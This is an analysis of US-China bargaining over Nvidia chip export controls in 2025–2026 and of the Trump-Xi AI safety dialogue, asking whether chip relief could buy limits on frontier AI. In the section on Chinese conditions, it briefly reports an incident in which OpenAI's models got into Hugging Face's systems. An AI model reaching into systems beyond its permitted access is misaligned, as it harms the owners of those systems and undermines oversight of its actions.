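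The fentanyl dealings suggest which parts of a deal can survive a quarrel. China kept its 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs when Washington blacklisted a Chinese police forensic institute, when Pelosi went to Taiwan and when Trump imposed his fentanyl tariff. Joint police work lapsed, and Beijing restored it only when relations improved. A Chinese law capping training runs might last as well as the ban. But foreign inspectors would need continuing permission to check the data centres, and Beijing could withdraw that permission as easily as it suspended the drug talks in 2022.

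## What happened when chip controls were bargained over in 2025 and 2026

Washington and Beijing bargained over chips at the same time as fentanyl. The Trump administration loosened its chip controls several times in 2025 in return for rare earths, other minerals or a share of American companies' sales. It isn't known to have asked for limits on Chinese AI.

| Date | What Washington gave | What it got | What followed |
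|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip | Progress on rare-earth magnets in the trade talks | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| August 2025 | Licences for the H20 and a similar AMD chip | 15 per cent of the companies' revenue from these sales | Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Pauses in Chinese mineral controls | Both governments extended the pauses into January 2027 |
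| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200 | 25 per cent of sales, and nothing visible from Beijing | Almost no chips moved for months, then Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth and stopped |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the export limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in 2023. *The H20 Problem*, a brief by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put pending orders from Chinese companies at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion. The buyers included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In April 2025 the administration blocked the sales. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on its unsold stock, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon 2025).

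Trump had also raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 per cent. Beijing retaliated by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need, according to The Japan Times. China supplies about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and the stoppage halted some industries in the United States and Europe. In late May Washington then blocked sales to China of chip design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals. It soon eased the restrictions on software and aircraft parts in trade talks, and in July it let Nvidia sell the H20 again.

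Officials defended the trade concessions as the way to get magnets shipped. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead defended the H20 decision by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and he dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Gordon thinks Chinese pressure probably played a role in the decision, and the timing supports him, but Lutnick's argument for the sale would have applied even without a magnet shortage.

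Beijing regained only the chip access it had in March, so in a narrow sense Washington gave nothing away. But Chinese officials had reason to conclude that cutting off magnets could help reverse an American chip control within three months. In the bargaining example, A improved its terms by threatening to throttle B, then lost more than it had gained when B threatened rare-earth curbs. Much the same happened in 2025, except that both governments carried out their threats.

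### Fifteen per cent of sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for export licences. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the arrangement a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries. Beijing conceded nothing for the licences, and the American companies made the payments, though they could try to pass the cost on to Chinese customers.

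Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the deal made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee". A sale in exchange for AI limits would be easier to defend against this complaint, because the limits would themselves make the United States safer. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, didn't want the government to have an incentive to sell China technology that would improve Chinese AI, an objection that would apply to both kinds of deal.

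Chinese officials then discouraged purchases. They warned companies doing government-related work against Nvidia's chips, and an outlet linked to state television wrote that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had suggested that Nvidia's chips could carry location tracking to catch smugglers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 was a security risk, and the company denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

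Beijing treated even a suggestion that chips report their location or count their own operations as a threat, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement. Such features would be among the least intrusive ways to check a cap on training, since inspectors would seldom need to enter a data centre. Beijing might accept them if both countries' chips had them and Chinese engineers could examine the design, but nobody has tried that.

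### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth pause

On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. According to Caixin (2025), a Chinese business publication, the rule covered any company at least 50 per cent owned by a blacklisted firm. Before that, a blacklisted company could often keep buying through a subsidiary. Beijing responded with additional controls on rare earths.

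After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year and Beijing paused its new rare-earth controls. China also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That ban, imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls, was a second case of Beijing restricting mineral exports in response to chip controls.

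Both governments have extended the exchange. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the rule's return from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On the day the rule would have returned, China extended its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

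Each side had given up a measure that it could quickly restore, which gave the other a reason to keep its word. Violations would also be much easier to spot than a secret training run. An American factory would notice within weeks if its magnets stopped arriving, and a Chinese subsidiary would find out as soon as a supplier refused an order.

The Busan exchange also didn't require Washington to supply chips. The administration gave up an expansion of its controls that had been in force for about six weeks, but kept its restrictions on AI chips.

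### The H200 for nothing in return

In December 2025, about six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25 per cent share of the sales. Phillips-Robins (2025) writes in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the H200 was some 30 per cent more powerful than Huawei's best chip. Phillips-Robins saw little logic in the timing, because Trump had just won a trade truce without offering chips and then offered them, apparently getting nothing from Beijing in return.

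Burnham (2025), in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, attributes the decision to Washington's fear of another trade disruption, which had grown so strong that Beijing could get concessions without asking for them. The administration's own explanation was that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers and deprive them of the revenue and experience they need to improve. If officials believed this, they saw the sale itself as a gain and had no reason to demand anything in return.

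Phillips-Robins thought Washington could still get something in return for the chips. Export licences can specify a quantity and an expiry date, and officials can revoke them, so the Commerce Department could release chips in batches and hold back each one until Beijing made progress on, say, rare-earth shipments. It had already done something similar in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of Nvidia processors. Six months later the department had approved 35,000, reportedly because Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to deliver promised investments first. A government could also trade chips for AI limits in stages, although the Gulf case involved a friendly country that wanted the chips.

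BIS put the H200 decision into effect on 13 January 2026. Applications moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo by the Institute for Security and Technology. The rule capped exports to China at half of a chip's US sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips, including AMD's equivalent. Nvidia had to route the H200s through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

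### Why the approved chips did not move

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had not shipped any. In July a US trade official said very few had gone to China and Hong Kong. In September Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

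A sale needed permission from both governments, which had different aims. Washington had attached its conditions to the licences, and Beijing wanted to protect Huawei's market. Soon after Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security was considering making buyers explain why Huawei's products wouldn't meet their needs. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) reports that China later told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. They were considering allowing H200s only for advanced research and development.

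Accounts differ on whether China approved any chip imports. Brookings described conditional approvals of some in February, while Bresnick wrote in June that the government had not approved any. Almost no chips arrived in the first half of the year.

Beijing's preferences for how companies use American chips would complicate a deal over frontier AI. Chinese officials were most willing to accept the chips for advanced research, which a limit on training would restrict, and least willing to accept them for everyday inference. If Washington offered H200s on condition that nobody trained frontier models on them, it would be offering them for everyday inference, which Beijing has reserved for Huawei.

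Trump and Xi discussed AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they "did not talk about chip export controls". Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. It argued that the controls helped China by forcing its companies to work with Chinese chips, and that Beijing could tolerate them as long as Washington didn't tighten them suddenly. A year earlier, relief from chip controls had been one of China's biggest requests.

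Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Either customs let some shipments through or the blockade was never complete. If the 25 per cent charge applied to all these sales, Washington collected about $600 million. The sales were worth 15 per cent as much as the H20 orders pending in early 2025.

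The shipments also stopped quickly. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The Nvidia affair and the November rule

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting the company for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November.

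On 16 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, BIS filed its toughest chip rule of his second term. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which suggests that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to handle the matter.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 1 per cent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Data centres that already provide Chinese customers with more than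 this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Companies also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. BIS will consider remote-access applications case by case, so the administration could relax the control for particular Chinese customers without rewriting it, which makes it easy to offer as a concession in negotiations.

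However, there is no sign that the administration adopted the rule as a bargaining move. It acted after a scandal and an election defeat, and it didn't ask Beijing for anything first. Trump then pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back, and the board reinstated him eleven days after he resigned. The company promised to make firms that rent out its chips verify who and where their users are (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*).

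### Beijing keeps its minerals flowing

China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its controls on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension had been due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse.

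The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives reasons for this restraint. Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he will see Trump again at a summit in Florida in December. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was treating the new curbs as separate from the truce while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

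Washington has twice tightened controls on chips since Trump returned to office, with different results. In April 2025 the H20 ban came with triple-digit tariffs, and Beijing cut off magnet exports. In November 2026 the new rule came alone, during a truce that both sides valued, and Beijing has so far only protested. It may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Any American attempt to use throttling to win AI limits therefore still risks mineral curbs, even though Beijing hasn't imposed them this time.

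### Did Beijing want the chips?

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, though Burnham wrote that China didn't. Besides the H20 orders, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly lobbied their government to allow H200 imports. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told Congress in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main constraint on their work.

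Smuggling and renting are better evidence, because companies paid for both and took risks to smuggle. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them, more than the H200 rule would have allowed.

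Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private sources, but they also use public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Some of this gap is normal, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first sent them, and some comes from ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI systems. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry and has argued for years that smuggling is widespread, so its estimate may be too high, but the prices are hard to explain otherwise.

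At those prices, companies were probably buying newer systems than the H200. That would explain why their demand for American technology didn't lead them to press Beijing harder to admit the licensed chips. They could get better chips through Malaysia, while Washington was offering an older chip with a surcharge and a record of the buyer.

Beijing may instead have feigned reluctance to get a better offer. It was cool towards the H20 in August 2025, and Washington offered a much stronger chip in December. But a government holding out for better terms eventually has to name them, and chip controls didn't come up at the May summit. Some of Beijing's measures would also be odd as bluffs. The order to buy more than half of data centre chips at home imposes costs on Chinese companies, and Beijing gave its chip factories a similar target for tools that Washington hadn't offered to sell. China's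 drive for self-reliance also began long before the US controls on AI chips.

Bresnick's explanation fits the evidence better than either of these. Beijing wants to build up Chinese chipmakers and have its laboratories use the best American computing in the meantime. Refusing licensed H200s helped the chipmakers and did little harm to the laboratories, as long as companies could rent or smuggle chips. American officials were therefore offering H200s to a country whose laboratories already had other ways to get American computing.

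If Beijing responds to the November rule by starting to admit H200s or asking Trump for relief, its indifference to the chips depended on the other supplies. If it holds out while its laboratories fall behind, it values self-reliance more than catching up, and Washington has much less to offer.

There are early signs that Chinese laboratories will suffer. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that the fallout could slow Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which had been closing in on their American rivals. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry expert who thinks the gap in model performance "could persist for quite some time". This is a notable admission because the newspaper usually plays down the effect of American controls. The article also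 stresses that Chinese chips can already handle much of the inference.

Nvidia has also reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have frozen loans for such projects. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, which leaves a large gap in the controls.

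### A transactional path and a strict one

Rhodium Group also compares regulated access with strict controls over the next few years. Under the first policy, which it calls transactional, Chinese companies would rent computing power from the big US cloud companies. Under the second, Washington would shut down smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 the United States would have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies under the transactional policy and twelve times as much under strict enforcement.

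If Chinese factories improve quickly, the difference between the two policies would be much smaller by 2030. Relief from the controls may therefore be worth the most to Beijing soon, before Chinese production can replace what Washington withholds. If the factories improve slowly, strict enforcement would widen the American lead further, and Washington could wait.

Rhodium Group argues that both policies depend on closing the unofficial routes, since Chinese companies wouldn't pay for regulated access if they could get unregulated access. A deal on AI limits also depends on closing those routes. Until November 2026, Washington was trying to trade relief from controls that Chinese companies could often avoid.

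Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and listens to advisers who disagree. In that case the controls would keep changing for reasons unrelated to AI safety, as they have since April 2025. Beijing would find it hard to value a promise of chip access that the next scandal or trade dispute could cancel. It also has little reason to accept AI limits in exchange for relief it has twice received without them.

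## The Trump-Xi AI talks of 2026 and the case for keeping chips out of them

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time and set up official talks on its risks, while their officials went on arguing about chips. Neither leader is publicly known to have offered to trade chip relief for AI limits. Several American analysts think Washington should not make such a trade, because they expect safety talks to go better if neither side has to give up something else in return.

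### Three meetings

| Meeting | Result on AI | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold talks between the two governments | Both governments, in separate remarks |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The White House, in a fact sheet |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans will always take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

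Both governments had become more worried about AI in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company did not release the model to the public but shared it with selected organisations so they could protect their systems. By July the group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

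Relations were poor in other ways around the time of the Beijing summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and that a memo by Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The two leaders still discussed AI, and Bessent said afterwards that the governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed an agreement to hold talks but described their purpose more broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Stan pointed out before the next summit that the leaders had signed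 nothing on AI.

The first formal AI talks under Trump took four months to arrange. Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York shortly before the Washington summit and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in 2024.

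The White House published the summit's results late on 25 September. The two governments would create a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump had begun to use the term, and the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

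At the summit, China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides promised to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Nothing in the public accounts indicates that either commitment depends on the AI dialogue.

Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's top requests that week. If so, Beijing's priorities had changed since May, when Trivium China concluded that Beijing no longer cared much about the controls. But there is no report that Xi offered limits on AI in return, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls.

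The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the tighter controls, and Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety so that the technology "always remains under human control". The account includes no reply from Trump on the subject.

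Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government put this understanding into a written statement after the talks, so it is hard for either to hold the other to it, or even to show what it covers. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a commander has authorised the system.

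### "We can't pause"

Neither government wanted to slow AI development, and both said so in the weeks before the Washington summit. On 8 September Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Four days later Amodei published a letter calling for an American-Chinese "speed limit" on AI. On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

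Guo Jiakun rejected the American debate on the same day, calling it "fear-mongering" that would hamper efforts toward sound global governance of AI (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*). Ten days later, on the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi didn't repeat that in public, but said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. But nothing he said committed China to slowing AI down, which is a different aim from keeping it under control.

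The two governments gave different reasons. Bessent said that Washington could not stop because Beijing would not, which leaves open whether he would want a pause that China joined. Chinese critics argued that the proposal was a trick. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power and will set his own pace. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's letter an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators described the official talks as an American idea, prompted by fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

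Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead depends on the kind of limit. If both countries had to slow down at the same rate, the gap would stay roughly the same. A ceiling high enough to bind only American developers would let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei called for a speed limit and, in the same letter, repeated that the United States should not sell China advanced chips, so Chinese readers had reason to expect a limit that would preserve the American lead.

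Beijing's view also depends on how soon it expects to catch up without a deal. The US Commerce Department estimated earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the frontier. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said in August that he wouldn't be surprised to see Chinese models lead at the frontier by the end of this year or next. If Beijing agreed with Delangue, it would see a freeze as giving up a lead it was about to gain.

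### What state television asked for

China Central Television, the state broadcaster, made the clearest public statement of Chinese terms around the beginning of September, in a post attacking Anthropic that included two conditions for talks on AI. Many observers read the post as a signal from the government, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank whose report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post in translation.

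The first condition was that the talks separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the second was that Washington prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The broadcaster argued that before asking China to restrict model releases or disclose risks, the United States should investigate companies like Anthropic, publish the rules they use to identify dangerous models or users, and submit them to independent audits.

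The Center for American Progress accepted the first condition as a starting point and thought the United States had already met most of the second. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the July incident, in which its models got into Hugging Face's systems. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. Washington had also restricted American models but not Chinese open ones. It had taken Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 gradually.

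This seems generous to Washington, because one state's audits will not begin for more than a year and the federal government has kept secret the framework it uses to review new models. A Chinese official could fairly answer that nobody outside the American government can check what the rules are, let alone whether companies follow them. Washington could still meet the condition easily by publishing the framework.

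Neither condition mentions chips or tariffs. Both ask Washington to change how it treats AI itself, which fits a government that wants evenly applied rules better than one that wants concessions in exchange. But the first could bring chips back into the talks. Beijing regards the chip controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese development, so its negotiators could present them as the obvious example of competition disguised as security. The foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, similarly warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

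### Who wanted restraint?

The demand for restraint came mainly from people who build AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made their case to the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check one another's promises. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. He had earlier told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

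Trump was not receptive. He phoned Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said that weekend "won't stop our progress".

In the bargaining example, State A valued the limit highly enough to offer State B concessions for it. In September 2026 people outside government, including Altman and Amodei, valued a limit highly, but they couldn't license Nvidia chips or cut tariffs. Suppose the American government valued a limit at zero, which is roughly what Trump said in public. B would still need concessions worth 10 to sign, A would offer nothing, and no arrangement of chips, tariffs or rare earths could produce a deal. Until at least one of the two governments wants a limit, neither has a reason to offer concessions for one.

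Public statements may understate what the governments want. Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in the same week his Treasury secretary, Bessent, was proposing a formal channel with Beijing. But the channel was for notifying each other of incidents and would not limit what anyone could train. According to Reuters, American officials had also floated an idea before the talks that would set no such limits, under which laboratories in both countries would "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

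The American government restrains AI developers when it sees a danger to the United States, as it did in June with Anthropic's models. So it places some value on limits, at least on the release of models that could help attackers. It has shown no such interest in limiting training.

Beijing might want American restraint more than it admits. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party is confident it can manage Chinese laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. A rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. This is an inference about Chinese leaders' thinking, but the broadcaster's demand that Washington deal with its own companies first is consistent with it. If it's right, China would benefit from a mutual limit even without American concessions, and would ask for less in return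 than the talk of fear-mongering suggests.

### The case for separate talks

MacCarthy and Schonander published their argument in July, before the first round of talks. They want officials and technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other.

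They specifically reject trading more powerful chips for Chinese restrictions on open-source models. They expect Beijing to see American pressure on its open models as a "backdoor way" of holding back its competitiveness. The United States also does not restrict its own open models, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value". Washington would therefore be giving China better chips to stop something that it encourages at home.

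They argue that Washington should neither offer chip relief in the safety talks nor use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do, as chip controls are meant to. They would also leave out Chinese access to American models such as Mythos, because any administration that offered it would face an uproar at home.

They build on the idea of "parallel" discussions and actions from Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. As they interpret it, each country would test models, adopt safety rules or restrain development because it thought the step worth taking, not on condition that the other did the same, and would tell the other. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) similarly think the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss.

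MacCarthy and Schonander's example of a successful parallel step is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy but not whether to follow it, because each already wanted to. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent describes it, looks like the same kind of step applied to a wider set of decisions.

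Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, but for nearly the opposite reasons from MacCarthy and Schonander. He wants tighter controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and he argues that tightening them wouldn't rule out cooperation on AI safety. He also wants the talks to produce agreements in which the United States accepts "modest constraints" on its AI capabilities in exchange for some constraints on Chinese AI development.

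Under McGuire's combination, Beijing would have to accept limits on its AI while Washington took away chips. Agreeing would bring no relief, because the controls would stay whatever happened in the talks, and for the same reason they would not work as a threat. Beijing would sign only if it wanted the limits for their own sake or thought the constraints on American laboratories were worth as much as those on its own.

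Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, takes a position between these two. He doesn't expect arms control, but he thinks the governments could agree on red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft, and set up a way to manage related crises. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too much for now. They would consider red lines only after years of contact had built some trust, or at least after what they call "a gradual process".

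Keeping chips out of the talks lets people who disagree about export controls support the same safety dialogue, a political advantage that supporters of separate talks rarely mention. MacCarthy thinks the controls are a policy of the past that pushes China towards self-sufficiency, and he would relax them. McGuire would tighten them. Both can support a dialogue that leaves chips out, but offering chip relief would lose McGuire's support, and threatening further cuts would lose MacCarthy's.

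### Geneva in 2024

American and Chinese officials had tried to hold a dialogue on AI risk before, meeting in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses in particular. The White House sent technical specialists led by Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation drifted from the risks to political and trade disputes.

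They blame the mismatch between the delegations and recommend that each side send senior officials together with real experts. Better delegations would help but may not solve the problem, because Beijing chose its delegation and may have sent diplomats in order to complain about trade. Washington can keep its own negotiators from raising chips, but if the Chinese side raises them, it has to choose between listening and ending the meeting. Wang Yi had already objected to separating issues in this way during the climate talks with Kerry.

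Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the 2026 talks, also negotiate tariffs. They have the authority that the Geneva delegations lacked, so agreements come faster, but they are also the people best placed to mix AI with trade. MacCarthy and Schonander warned against delegations without technical expertise. They wanted regular exchanges between testing specialists, and a channel run by trade negotiators is far from that. The technical discussions planned for November were supposed to begin to fill that gap.

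### What separate talks have produced

The dialogue has continued through several disputes that could have ended it. In early September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy had called an earlier accusation "baseless". The talks with He Lifeng went ahead less than two weeks after the September accusation.

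The Nvidia affair in November was a harder test. When the scandal broke, Thorbecke wrote that it had extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026) answered in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Washington would tighten its chip controls but that the dialogue would probably continue. Both predictions proved correct within a week. By December, Thorbecke herself wrote that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

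Keeping chips out of the talks is only part of the reason the dialogue survived November. Both leaders wanted calm relations while they prepared for summits, and the trade truce and the rare-earth suspensions survived too. The dialogue was also easy to keep because it required so little. It has not yet been through a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing broke off climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and it would lose no more by breaking off the AI talks.

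The talks have produced no limits on frontier AI. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress proposed five results for the two governments to aim for. Washington and Beijing agreed to the first, an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The think tank also wanted a working group on pacing, but the governments only set a date for another meeting, whose announced subject was risks and benefits in general. They announced no shared definition of a security threat, no commitment to publish safety research, and no joint statement on losing control of AI.

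It is too early to fault the dialogue for producing no limits. The first strategic arms agreements took two and a half years of formal negotiation, and the United States and China have been discussing AI under Trump for only a few months. MacCarthy and Schonander would also say that they never meant the talks to produce limits. Their standard is whether experts on each side now know more about the other's tests and safeguards, and neither government has published anything that would show whether they do.

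### When one side sees no reason to act

Under parallel action, each country does only what it already thinks worth doing, so the talks cannot get anything from a government that sees no reason of its own to act. In the bargaining example, the state that valued a limit at −10 would go on training.

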